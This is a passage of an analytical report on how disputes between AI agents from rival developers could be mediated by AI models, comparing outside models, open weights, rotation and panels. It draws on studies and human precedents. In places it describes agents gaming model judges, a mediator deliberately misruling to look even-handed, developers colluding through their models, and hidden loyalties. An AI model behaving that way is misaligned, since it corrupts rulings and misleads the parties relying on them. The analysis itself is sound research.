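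Governments' use of third parties fits this distinction. *Bias and the Effectiveness of Third-Party Conflict Management Mechanisms* (Gent and Shannon, 2011) examined disputes over rivers, seas and territory. Biased third parties were more likely to take on light tasks, such as good offices (helping the sides to talk), and less likely to arbitrate. States can refuse arbitration more easily than a small firm can refuse a platform's terms, but caution about biased arbitrators seems just as sensible for AI agents.

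Kydd's point about refusal probably applies to rulings too. If one side refuses a mediator that would examine the evidence, the other may infer that the refusing side has a weak case. Visible bias in the mediator makes refusal easier, because a side with a weak case can give the mediator's maker as its reason. A party model may therefore be turned down in cases that it would have decided correctly.

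A mediator that issues rulings can also have its own reason to mislead. *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?* shows in a theoretical model that when litigants can see an arbitrator's past decisions, the arbitrator may rule incorrectly to avoid looking biased. If a Claude mediator had found for the Claude side in seven of its last ten cases, because that side had the better argument each time, Anthropic would have a commercial reason to want the next ruling to go against the Claude side, even if that side deserved to win again. An even record would reassure the rival, but it wouldn't prove that the rulings were right.

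## Would an outside supplier's or an open-weight model be neutral enough?

If the mediator comes from a developer with no agent in the dispute, neither side has to accept a mediator built by its rival. For example, Google's Gemini could mediate between a Claude agent and a GPT agent. Outside models come in three kinds, which differ mainly in how much the two sides can check.

A closed model like Gemini runs only where its developer allows, and nobody outside the company can examine its parameters. Its main advantage is capability, since the best models are closed. Its developer also gains nothing directly when either side wins.

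An open-weight model can run anywhere, so the sides can hire a neutral host, such as a university or an arbitration body, to run it. Each side can then rerun the case on its own copy to check the ruling.

With a fully open model, the developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights, so a side can search the data for its rival's outputs. The best-known examples are Olmo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and Switzerland's Apertus. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a public consortium trained Apertus on public supercomputers, so no shareholder has a stake in its rulings. Such models are rare. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla looked at came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

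### What rerunning a case can show

Suppose a neutral host runs an open-weight mediator and it rules for the seller. The host gives both sides the model's exact input text and settings. The buyer runs the same text through its own copy of the model. If that copy keeps ruling for the buyer, the host probably changed something.

The buyer can also test the mediator by swapping the order of the two submissions, or by rewording the seller's messages without changing their content. If the ruling changes, the buyer has evidence of a problem from a single case, whereas counting rulings would take hundreds of cases.

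One rerun isn't enough, though, because language models normally choose words partly at random, and switching this off doesn't make them fully consistent. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge with the randomness setting at zero still changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items. The sides should therefore agree beforehand to run each case many times and accept the majority ruling. A count of 26 to 24 would mean the case was close. If the host's ruling never appears in 50 reruns, they have good reason to suspect the host.

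Rerunning a case is cheap if another company hosts the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lists DeepSeek's price for its open-weight V4 Pro as $1.74 per million input tokens. At that price, reading a 50,000-token case file 50 times would cost about $4.35, plus a small charge for generating the rulings.

Running a large model privately is harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, it fills three terabytes of memory, so most firms would have to rent the machines. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on cloud machines, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check its setup. Two sides could check a host's setup in much the same way.

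### Training on a rival's outputs

Developers often train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. A model's *lineage* is the models and data that went into it. An outside model trained on GPT's outputs may share some of GPT's style and assumptions, and so favour a GPT agent.

The developers of many of the strongest open-weight models face accusations of this kind. In a joint advisory on distillation from September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of training on the outputs of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. They also say the skills DeepSeek copied include legal work, which is close to what a mediator does.

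The American developers make similar accusations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). The accusers are competitors and a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead, so two rivals choosing a mediator shouldn't take every detail as settled. Distillation also isn't improper in itself, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models.

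It is much less clear that lineage biases a model's rulings. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites research in which judges preferred the outputs of models that had learned from them. But an outside mediator would be judging a model it had learned from.

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) also looked for favouritism towards student models. They trained two small models on dental hygiene coaching written by Claude Sonnet 5 and had five judges score the models' answers. No judge met the study's criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data. The study was small, and no dental expert graded the answers.

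A student model may still favour its teacher, because training on a model's outputs makes that model's text more predictable to the student. Awuni and colleagues found that predictability accounted for more than half of the same-family effect. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, through distillation or similar data, and that there is no settled way to measure how related they are.

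If the mediator learned from both sides' models, the resulting tilts partly cancel. Suppose training on Claude's outputs gave an outside model half of a five-point tilt towards Claude agents (2.5 points), and training on GPT's outputs gave it a fifth of a five-point tilt towards GPT agents (1 point). The net tilt would be 1.5 points towards Claude agents. Each side could tolerate a tilt of 10 in the earlier dispute over 100 credits, so the GPT side should easily accept this one.

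A tilt this small is nearly impossible to find from the rulings alone. The GPT side would need roughly 8,700 comparable cases to detect it by the same standard as in the earlier 55% example. A grading experiment beforehand is a better test, because many judges can compare the same texts. If the model is fully open, the sides can also search its training data for each rival's outputs, although they would miss unlabeled chatbot text posted on the web.

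### How far behind are open-weight models?

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap from the date a closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

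The gap can be larger on tests that a model's developer didn't choose. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was about two months behind, but CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, put the lag at about eight months. Two rivals choosing a mediator should also run their own tests, using private disputes whose right answers they already know.

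The gap also depends on the skill. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. No one seems to have measured the gap for settling disputes.

A lag of a few months probably matters little when the mediator only has to compare two documents. Mahbub and Feng found that bigger models are generally more accurate judges and less sensitive to the order of the answers. But a judge doesn't have to be newer than the models it compares. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used top models from one half-year to compare the answers of models from the next. The comparisons predicted the newer models' abilities better than scoring each answer separately did, and the choice of judge among the three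 strongest older models made little difference. These results are averages over many answers, and a judge can rank models well but still get individual cases wrong.

DeShong and colleagues' results suggest that even a fairly small model might be good enough. On six of their seven measures, they couldn't detect a difference between how well Qwen3.8-27B agreed with two commercial judges and how well those judges agreed with each other. With 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.8-27B is less than a hundredth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

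The lag matters more when a stronger agent is trying to persuade the mediator. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about science and technology. Human judges improved from 41% correct before the debate to 58% after it, but weaker models acting as judges mostly did not improve. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Sonnet 4 came out about six months before Opus 4.5, and Amazon Ergo trails the leading closed models by roughly the same amount.

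*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. A strong model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. In three of the five pairings, the judge did significantly better with the critic than with the proposer alone. One of these judges, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only an eighth of the puzzles by itself. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them.

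In a dispute, the opposing agent acts as the critic, so a strong opponent can partly make up for a weaker mediator. But Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree with the proposer. An agent acting for a buyer will probably find fault with the seller's account even when it is accurate, so the mediator learns less from its objections.

The procedure can also help a weaker mediator. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did about 6% better when two stronger models worked through their disagreement step by step than when the models debated, though stronger judges did slightly worse. The two agents could first list the facts they agree on, so that the mediator has to rule only on what they still dispute.

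None of this helps a side whose own agent is weak. If the seller's agent is much better at arguing than the buyer's, a weaker mediator may fail to notice the seller's errors, and the buyer's agent won't point them out. The buyer therefore has the most reason to prefer a strong closed model.

### What the supplier wants

A supplier with no agent in the case can still care who wins. Google and Amazon have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so OpenAI could reasonably object to Gemini or Amazon Ergo mediating a dispute between a Claude agent and a GPT agent.

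The supplier of a closed model may also want to please its best customers. If a large retailer brings 10,000 cases a year and each of its opponents brings only one, the supplier has much more to lose by annoying the retailer. The supplier can also change the model at any time. It won't necessarily cheat, since it could lose the whole business if it were caught, but the sides have little way to check whether it has.

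Open weights mostly remove this problem. A developer that published its model in November can't adjust the copy that two firms use for a dispute in December. Any favouritism has to come from training, which happened before the developer knew about the case. The host still earns fees and may want to please the retailer, but rerunning the model would reveal whether the host had altered a ruling.

National origin is a further concern, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. This may matter less in a dispute between Claude and GPT agents. Moonshot has quarrelled with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a grudge against both wouldn't obviously favour either one. The risk of bias is greater when one side is a Chinese company, or when the dispute touches on something the Chinese government cares about.

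The government evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 didn't test whether a model rules fairly between a Chinese firm and an American one. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 covered hacking. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on that test, against an average of 76.2% for top American models.

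Researchers could test this by giving a model the same contract dispute several times and changing only the firms' nationalities. That might not reveal a deliberately hidden loyalty, which a joint audit should look for. Sides that are still worried can use Amazon Ergo instead, though it is about three months further behind and Amazon has an interest in Anthropic.

### Practising against a public mediator

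Publishing the weights also lets each side practise its arguments on the mediator before the case begins. Suppose a seller has a weak case that the mediator would accept in only three out of ten wordings. If the seller submits one wording untested, it wins 30% of the time. If it first tries ten independent wordings on its own copy, it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of finding one that works. In practice it would do less well, because it has to guess what the buyer will submit.

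Model judges seem easy to sway. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that irrelevant features, such as an answer's length or an appeal to authority, strongly influenced most of the judges it tested, including some capable ones.

Training an agent against a particular judge can make the problem worse. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models to win a fixed judge's approval for their answers to school mathematics problems. In one case, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Within a model family, larger judges were harder to fool. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also treats gaming the judge as the default result of training models to debate without rules that restrict them.

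Keeping a mediator's weights secret doesn't prevent practice, because anyone can pay to use a commercial model and rehearse against it, although the developer could notice and limit this. If the mediator is one party's own model, that party can practise in private as much as it likes, and the other side can't. Open weights at least give both sides the same opportunity.

If both sides have the same opportunity to look for misleading arguments and find equally misleading ones, neither has an advantage on average, but the mediator makes more mistakes. The side with more computing power can also search longer. Requiring short submissions in a fixed format leaves less room for such arguments, as does relying on delivery logs and payment records wherever possible.

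The host could also write part of the mediator's instructions itself and keep that part secret until the ruling. Before the case, it would give both sides a digital fingerprint of the text so they could detect any later change. Neither side could then rehearse against the exact mediator, but both could rerun the case afterwards. The host would need to write new instructions for each case, and both sides would have to trust it not to leak them.

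### Who runs the model and who can read the files?

Whoever runs the mediator can usually read what the sides submit. A closed model's developer often runs it, and that developer may compete with both sides' developers. A contract can forbid it from keeping the submissions or training on them, but the sides can't easily verify that it complies.

Users who run an open-weight model on a private machine don't need to send anything back to its developer. UK AISI lists this among the benefits of open weights, along with the fact that the developer can't change or withdraw a model already in use. So two American firms could use a Chinese model without sending a Chinese company any of their files.

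The developers would have to trust the host instead, and the obvious hosts aren't all neutral. Amazon and Google rent out much of the world's computing power, and Microsoft, another large cloud company, is a major investor in OpenAI. An arbitration body with its own machines would be more independent, though it could run a small model like Qwen3.8-27B much more easily than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Confidentiality also conflicts with the main advantage of open weights, which is that either side can rerun a case to check the ruling. To do that, a side needs every input the mediator received. If the seller told the mediator in confidence that it would settle for 30 credits, the buyer can't check the ruling without learning that figure.

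When the mediator issues a binding ruling, the simplest solution is to use only material that both sides have seen. Each side can then answer the other's evidence and rerun the whole case. When the mediator suggests a better deal instead, it often needs private information to make a useful suggestion. In that case, an examiner whom both sides trust could rerun the case for them, under a duty to keep the files secret.

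There is little experience to go on. Before their own experiment with web domains, Yang and Nyarko knew of no published study in which a model received confidential information from two real parties and then proposed a replacement deal that would bind them if both accepted. Neither side in that experiment needed to check the model's reasoning, because each could veto the proposal. A side that has given up its veto needs that check much more, and should be wary of a mediator that has confidential information the side can't see.

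## Does taking turns between the developers cancel the bias?

Two developers that can't agree on an outside supplier can split the cases between their own models. The models' biases toward their own developers cancel on average if they are equally strong and the two models mediate cases of equal value. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly.

### Three ways to take turns

Under strict alternation, one developer's model mediates the first case, the other's mediates the second, and so on. Under a random draw, a coin toss picks the model after a side files a case. Under fixed terms, one model mediates every case for a set period, such as six months, and then the other takes over.

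Strict alternation guarantees equal turns, but both sides know which model comes next. A random draw hides this but can divide the cases unevenly. Over ten cases, there is a 34% chance that one of the models handles seven or more. Fixed terms are the simplest to run, but they give a side months to plan around the schedule.

Two rival developers can toss a fair coin without trusting each other. Each picks a long random number and sends the other a digital fingerprint of it, then both reveal their numbers. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's, because the fingerprint would no longer match. If the sum is even, the first developer's model mediates, and if it is odd, the second's does.

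In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) tested rotation on models that graded other models' answers. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 80 two-part questions and also graded all the answers. The smallest model, from the Qwen family, tied for first place in its own grading, but the five models together ranked it last.

The researchers then simulated smaller evaluations, with five gradings per question, and checked how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice. It differed 51% of the time when one judge did all the grading, 33% when they drew a judge at random for each answer, and 20% when the judges took strict turns. Strict turns did better than random draws because each judge graded equally often.

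However, Zhu and colleagues measured success against the panel's own average, so they counted any bias in that average as zero, even though that bias is the problem for two rivals. Nobody appears to have published a trial of rotating models in live disputes between agents.

### What equal turns leave over

Suppose a buyer's agent runs on Gemma, a seller's agent runs on Llama, and the two families' models take turns as mediator. In Awuni and colleagues' grading experiment, the same-family lift was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. If these were the tilts in disputes over 100 credits, the buyer would expect 58.4 credits in Gemma's turns and 46.6 in Llama's, or 52.5 on average. The leftover tilt towards the buyer is

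(8.4 − 3.4) / 2 = 2.5 points.

The true figure is probably closer to 1.9, because the lift is about a third larger than the tilt.

Rotation is only slightly better here than using the Llama model for every case, which would leave a tilt of 3.4 points towards the seller. If one model's tilt is more than three times the other's, rotation is worse than using the less biased model alone. For example, with opposite tilts of 12 and 3 points, equal turns leave a tilt of 4.5 points, while the less biased model alone leaves 3.

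Two sides that have measured each model's bias could also split the cases unequally between the models. If Gemma handled 29% of the cases and Llama 71%, the average bias would be zero. But a measurement from one kind of case may not hold for another. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge of general questions and one of the harshest judges of simulated therapy sessions. Being equally harsh to everyone doesn't favour either side, but favouritism also varied between tasks in the grading experiments.

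### Wrong rulings don't cancel

If Gemma and Llama each mediated 50 of 100 close cases, Gemma would give the buyer about 4.2 cases that an even-handed mediator would have given the seller. Llama would give the seller about 1.7 that should have gone to the buyer. That leaves a net bias of 2.5 cases toward the buyer but a total of 5.9 wrong rulings, because rotation spreads the errors over both sides without reducing their number.

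When developers take turns supplying the mediator, each one's losses and gains from bias roughly cancel over thousands of cases. But a small firm with a single dispute worth a year's profit gets only one mediator. If that mediator is the other side's model, the firm has no later case in which to recover the loss, and the benefit of the next turn goes to some other customer.

A random draw only partly helps such a firm. If both models have a tilt of 5, the firm has an even chance of winning before the draw, as it would with an even-handed mediator. After an unlucky draw, its chance falls to 45%. If it could expect 47 credits without a mediator, it would agree to the draw beforehand but want to leave after an unlucky result. Both sides therefore have to commit before they know the result.

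### Large cases and chosen dates

Even with equal turns, one developer's model can decide far more money than the other's. If one model mediates a dispute over 1,000 credits and the other mediates one over 10, and each tilts the result toward its own developer's side by 5% of the amount in dispute, the first side gains 50 credits and loses only half a credit. The sides can reduce this problem by rotating separately for large and small cases, or by giving the next large case to whichever model has decided less money so far.

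A side can also choose when to bring a dispute. Under strict alternation, a seller who sees that the buyer's model will mediate next can file a trivial claim to use up that turn, then file the claim it cares about. Under fixed terms, the seller can wait until the buyer's model finishes its term. If everyone does this, each mediator favours whoever filed the case, and the biases cancel only if both sides file claims of equal total value. In a market where buyers pay in advance, buyers would probably file most of the claims.

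Drawing the mediator after a case is filed prevents this, as long as a side can't withdraw its case and refile it in the hope of a better draw.

### Will each side hold back because the other's turn comes next?

A developer may be able to adjust how strongly its model favours its own side. Game theory offers an argument that taking turns would restrain the developer. Suppose a developer can use its turn to shift a ruling so that its side gains 15 credits and the other loses 20, with 5 wasted on arguing over the distorted result. If both developers do this, each side gains 15 on its own developer's turn and loses 20 on the other's, so both would do better if both held back. Each can offer to hold back as long as the other does, and threaten to exploit all its later turns if the other doesn't.

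Whether the threat works depends on how much the sides care about future cases. Say a credit in the next case is worth *d* credits now, where *d* is between 0 and 1. A developer that breaks the arrangement gains 15 now, loses 20 in the next case, gains 15 in the one after, and so on:

15 − 20*d* + 15*d*² − 20*d*³ + … = (15 − 20*d*) / (1 − *d*²)

This is negative when *d* is above 0.75, so both sides hold back if the next case matters to them more than three-quarters as much as the current one.

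If every credit one side takes is a credit the other loses, the threshold rises to 1 and the threat fails, because the side that takes first always stays ahead. Rotation encourages restraint only if unfair rulings hurt both sides, for example by driving users away or ending the arrangement. Even then, a side whose model is mediating an unusually large case is strongly tempted to take what it can.

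The other side also has to notice the bias before it can retaliate. By the same standard as in the 55% example, it would need about 85 of the model's rulings to detect a tilt of 15 points. And retaliation can only deter a bias that the developer controls. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favour text they can predict, which seems more like a habit acquired in training than a strategy, and a developer would have to find that habit before it could remove it.

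If the developers stop showing restraint, each may take as much as it can in its own turn. The totals could still look balanced even though the mediator favoured its own side in nearly every case.

### The rotating presidency of the EU Council

The best human evidence on rotation comes from the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws. A different state holds the presidency every six months. That state chairs the meetings and proposes compromises while remaining a party to the negotiations. Its role is much like that of a party model serving its term, except that the state can't impose a ruling.

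The Council's handbook requires the presidency to be neutral. *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Häge, 2019) reviews cases of both restraint and abuse. In 2007, Germany set aside its own position on relations with Russia to build a common one. In 2000, France put forward "compromise" proposals that matched its own position. In 1999, Germany delayed a law on scrapped cars that governments had informally agreed on, and used the time to gather votes against it.

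Statistical studies suggest that holding the chair benefits a state. In *The Council Presidency in the European Union*, Thomson (2008) found that outcomes were more favourable to the state in the chair when the Council adopted a law than to other states. The data covered 66 proposals, and experts placed each government's position and the final outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, reports that the result was significant only at the 10% level.

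Warntjen reanalysed 94 issues from the same data. For each one, he calculated the outcome that hard bargaining would produce if the presidency had no special influence, then checked whether the real outcome was closer to what a given state wanted. For a state without the European Commission's support, the real outcome was closer 14.5% of the time normally and 30.8% of the time when the state held the presidency at the final stage. With a model of compromise, the figures were 28.2% and 43.7%. Holding the presidency at earlier stages had no consistent effect.

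Häge points out that a presidency tends to push through the proposals it likes and shelve the others, as Britain did in 1992 with a law on working time. Part of the apparent gain in these studies may therefore come from choosing when to finish a negotiation. This is still a problem for two developers considering fixed terms, because a side that controls the timing can gain even if its model judges fairly.

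The EU also shows that presidency terms of equal length can have unequal value. The Council settles the EU budget between July and December. Carnegie and Marinov (2017), in *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion*, found that countries received considerably more EU aid when their former colonial ruler held the presidency during budget-making. Iannantuoni (2021), in *Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation*, doubts that this holds for all former rulers and colonies, but finds in preliminary work that presidencies shift aid towards their own broader priorities. In 1993, the EU changed the order of rotation so that no state would hold the presidency in the same half of the year twice in a row.

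### Why cricket gave up home umpires

Until 1994, both on-field umpires in Test cricket, which is played between national teams, came from the host country. Because teams took turns hosting, this was close to a rotation of umpires from each side. The sport's governing body then required one of the two umpires to be neutral, and from 2002 both.

In *Home bias in officiating*, Sacheti, Gregory-Smith and Paton (2015) counted "leg before wicket" (LBW) dismissals in 1,000 cricket matches from 1986 to 2012. In an LBW dismissal, the umpire rules that the batsman's leg stopped a ball that would have hit the wicket. Umpires make this judgement within seconds, and it is often controversial.

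| Umpires | LBWs per innings, home team | LBWs per innings, visitors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two home | 1.32 | 1.57 | 0.25 |
| One home, one neutral | 1.28 | 1.42 | 0.14 |
| Two neutral | 1.46 | 1.47 | 0.01 |

After adjusting for team strength and other factors, Sacheti and colleagues estimated a home advantage of 0.28 leg-before-wicket (LBW) decisions per innings with two home umpires and 0.13 with one. With two neutral umpires, the advantage was not statistically significant. The bias was larger in the second half of matches, when crowds are usually smaller but a decision affects the result more directly. They therefore attribute it to favouritism more than to crowd pressure.

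Taking turns as host probably didn't cancel this bias for every pair of teams. Over the whole period, visiting teams suffered 0.60 more LBWs per innings than the home team in Pakistan, but 0.01 fewer in England. These raw figures include matches with neutral umpires and partly reflect how good the teams were. But if umpires caused even some of the difference between the two countries, the bias would not have cancelled out for two such teams that hosted each other equally often.

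Scrutiny seems to reduce umpires' bias in some circumstances. Fernando and George (2022) found that home umpires were less biased when they worked beside a neutral colleague, but that evaluation by less visible monitors made no difference. Home umpires returned during the Covid-19 pandemic, under much closer scrutiny than before 1994. Chowdhury, Jewell and Singleton (2024), in *Can awareness reduce (and reverse) identity-driven bias in judgement?*, found that the home advantage in LBW decisions vanished and that these umpires seemed to favour the visitors, especially in close decisions. Some stadiums were also empty, so scrutiny may not fully explain the change. A developer anxious to look fair might overcorrect its model in the same way.

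### When the umpire is a model

Any restraint on a model's bias has to come from its training and its developer, because a model won't feel embarrassed about showing bias in front of a neutral colleague. But the other side can test the model before its turn as mediator begins, and the two sides can require the developer to leave it unchanged until the turn ends.

Rotation also lets both developers see confidential files if each runs its own model. EU presidencies talk privately with governments to learn how much each government will concede, and Warntjen suspects that this knowledge helps explain the presidencies' advantage. A developer that learns the lowest price a rival's customer will accept will still know it after its turn ends.

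The most important difference is that models don't have to take turns. Only one government can chair a meeting, but two models can read the same file at little cost, so both could rule on every case. When they agree, the losing side's own model has ruled against it, so that side has little to complain about. When they disagree, a coin toss between the two rulings gives each side the same chances as picking the mediator at random. The sides also learn which cases depended on the choice of model.

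With tilts of 8.4 and 3.4, the Gemma and Llama models would disagree in at least 12 of every 100 close cases. From a record of these disagreements, the sides could roughly estimate the combined size of the two tilts, but not which model's tilt was larger. To settle a disagreement on its merits instead of by chance, they would need a third opinion, which would turn the pair into a panel.

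## Does a panel of models from several developers cancel the bias?

If two party models disagree about a case, a third model from a developer with no agent in the dispute can break the tie, so the three can decide every case by majority vote. When the two party models favour their own sides equally strongly, their biases cancel, and only the third model's bias can tilt the result. Grading experiments suggest that mixed panels reduce favouritism. But these panels correct fewer mistakes than expected for their size, because models from different developers often get the same cases wrong.

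### Two party models and a third

In a close case between a buyer and a seller, an even-handed model would find for each side half the time. In this example, the buyer's party model votes for the buyer with probability 0.5 + b, the seller's party model votes for the seller with the same probability, and the third model votes for the buyer with probability 0.5 + c. We assume for now that they vote independently.

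Both party models vote for the buyer with probability (0.5 + b)(0.5 − b) = 0.25 − b², and both vote for the seller equally often. In the remaining 0.5 + 2b² of cases they split, and the third model decides. The buyer therefore wins with probability

(0.25 − b²) + (0.5 + 2b²)(0.5 + c) = 0.5 + c(0.5 + 2b²).

If the third model is even-handed, c is zero and each side wins half the time, however partisan the party models are. If it leans, how much the lean affects the result depends on how often the party models split. The table shows this for a third model that leans 4 points towards the buyer.

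| Leaning of each party model (points) | Cases in which they split | Panel's tilt towards the buyer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 50.5% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 58% | 2.3 |
| 40 | 82% | 3.3 |
| 50 (always votes for its own side) | 100% | 4.0 |

The panel halves the third model's bias if the leaning is five points, as the grading experiments suggest. But if two members are fully partisan, the third model is effectively the only mediator.

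The parties' models rarely lean by exactly the same amount. If the buyer's model leans by a, the seller's by b, and the third is even-handed, the same calculation gives the buyer 0.5 + (a − b)/2. For the Gemma and Llama models in the rotation example, the tilt, (a − b)/2, is again 2.5 points. Unlike rotation, the panel applies the same tilt to every case, so a small firm with a single dispute can't be unlucky in which model it draws.

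A larger panel further reduces the party models' influence. With three unbiased outside models instead of one, the remaining tilt from the Gemma and Llama models would be 1.9 points.

Independence is a strong assumption. At the opposite extreme, all three models rank cases identically, from clearly the seller's to clearly the buyer's, and differ only in where they draw the line. Suppose the buyer's and seller's models each draw it slightly in their own party's favour. If the third model's line lies between theirs, the third model is always in the majority, so the panel's result has the third model's full leaning, and a difference between the party models' leanings has no effect. Real panels probably fall between these extremes, so the choice of the third model matters at least as much as the formula suggests.

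### What the party models add

The best reason to use a panel rather than the third model alone is accuracy. Suppose a case has a right answer and each model finds it 80% of the time. Rotating single mediators would still give 80% accuracy, but three independent models voting by majority would be right about 90% of the time. That figure barely changes if the two party models lean toward their own sides by an equal five percentage points.

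A unanimous ruling is also easier to accept, as with two party models, because the losing side's own model voted for the ruling.

However, each developer can gain by making its model more partisan. If the third model is even-handed, each extra point of bias moves the result by half a point. If both developers make their models always support their own sides, neither gains, and the panel's accuracy falls back to the third model's 80%. Locking in both developers' models before any dispute arises would limit this.

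### Mixed panels of people

Arbitration tribunals often have the same structure as this panel, with one arbitrator appointed by each side and a third person as chair. It is hard to tell from past rulings whether appointment itself biases arbitrators, because each side tends to choose people who already see such cases its way. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, avoided this problem by running survey experiments in which they varied which side had appointed the arbitration professionals taking part. The professionals tended to favour the side that had appointed them.

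A model might also react to being told which side nominated it, so its instructions shouldn't mention this. But most of a party model's leaning seems to come from the text it reads, and leaving out the nomination won't remove that.

In sports judging, the other panel members can either correct for a biased judge or make the bias worse. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that judges in both ski jumping and figure skating scored their compatriots higher than the rest of the panel did. The other judges compensated for this bias in ski jumping, but in figure skating they appeared to vote in blocs and trade favours.

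Zitzewitz links the difference to how judges were chosen in each sport. Ski jumping judges were chosen centrally, and the more biased ones were less likely to reach the Olympics. National federations chose the skating judges, and the more biased ones were more likely to go.

Developers could also agree to favour each other's agents. Suppose Gemini is the third model when a Claude agent faces a GPT agent, and Claude is the third model when a Gemini agent faces a GPT agent. Google and Anthropic would both gain if each third model favoured the other's agent over the GPT agent. The formula treats c as a fixed property of the third model, but developers could influence it through such a deal. These deals would be harder to sustain if an independent body chose the third model from a list long enough that no two developers' models met regularly.

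### How many votes is a panel worth?

The rise from 80% to 90% depends on the three models making different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A mediator does something similar when it compares a delivery report with a promise. Kohli used 1,000 pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and counted their most common answer as correct.

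The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

Kohli expresses this as a number of *effective votes*, meaning the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel. For k judges, the formula is

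effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 1 if the judges always fail on the same items, and 0 if one judge's mistakes don't help to predict another's. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At the same correlation, three models are worth about 1.7 votes, and no panel of any size can reach 2.6.

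A simple model of this correlation assumes that the three models, each right 80% of the time, all give the same verdict for the same reason in 39% of cases and judge independently in the rest. Their majority is then right about 86% of the time, which is still better than one model but loses a good part of the gain that fully independent judgments would give.

Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce correlated errors. Two models from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 average for models from different families. The three most similar pairs all combined models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60) and GPT-4o with Claude (0.59). When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93, because the best models tended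 to fail on the same difficult items.

The result held when Kohli changed the wording of the question, the order of the possible answers and the randomness setting. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, which left 1.94 effective votes. On a separate test in which judges chose the better of two answers, the panel had 1.99 effective votes. Weighting the models by their accuracy, or using a standard statistical method to estimate which models to trust, recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

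Human panels seem to do better than model panels. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on these kinds of tasks. But this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, and their own majority defined the correct answers, which probably makes them look more accurate than they are.

This isn't enough reason to give up on panels. The nine models Kohli tested are old as of December 2026, and newer ones may overlap more or less. A single model often matched or beat the panel, but it wasn't always the same one. Qwen3-32B came first on one set of sentence pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. To rely on a single model, two rivals would have to know in advance which one suits their disputes, then agree to use it even if one of them had made it.

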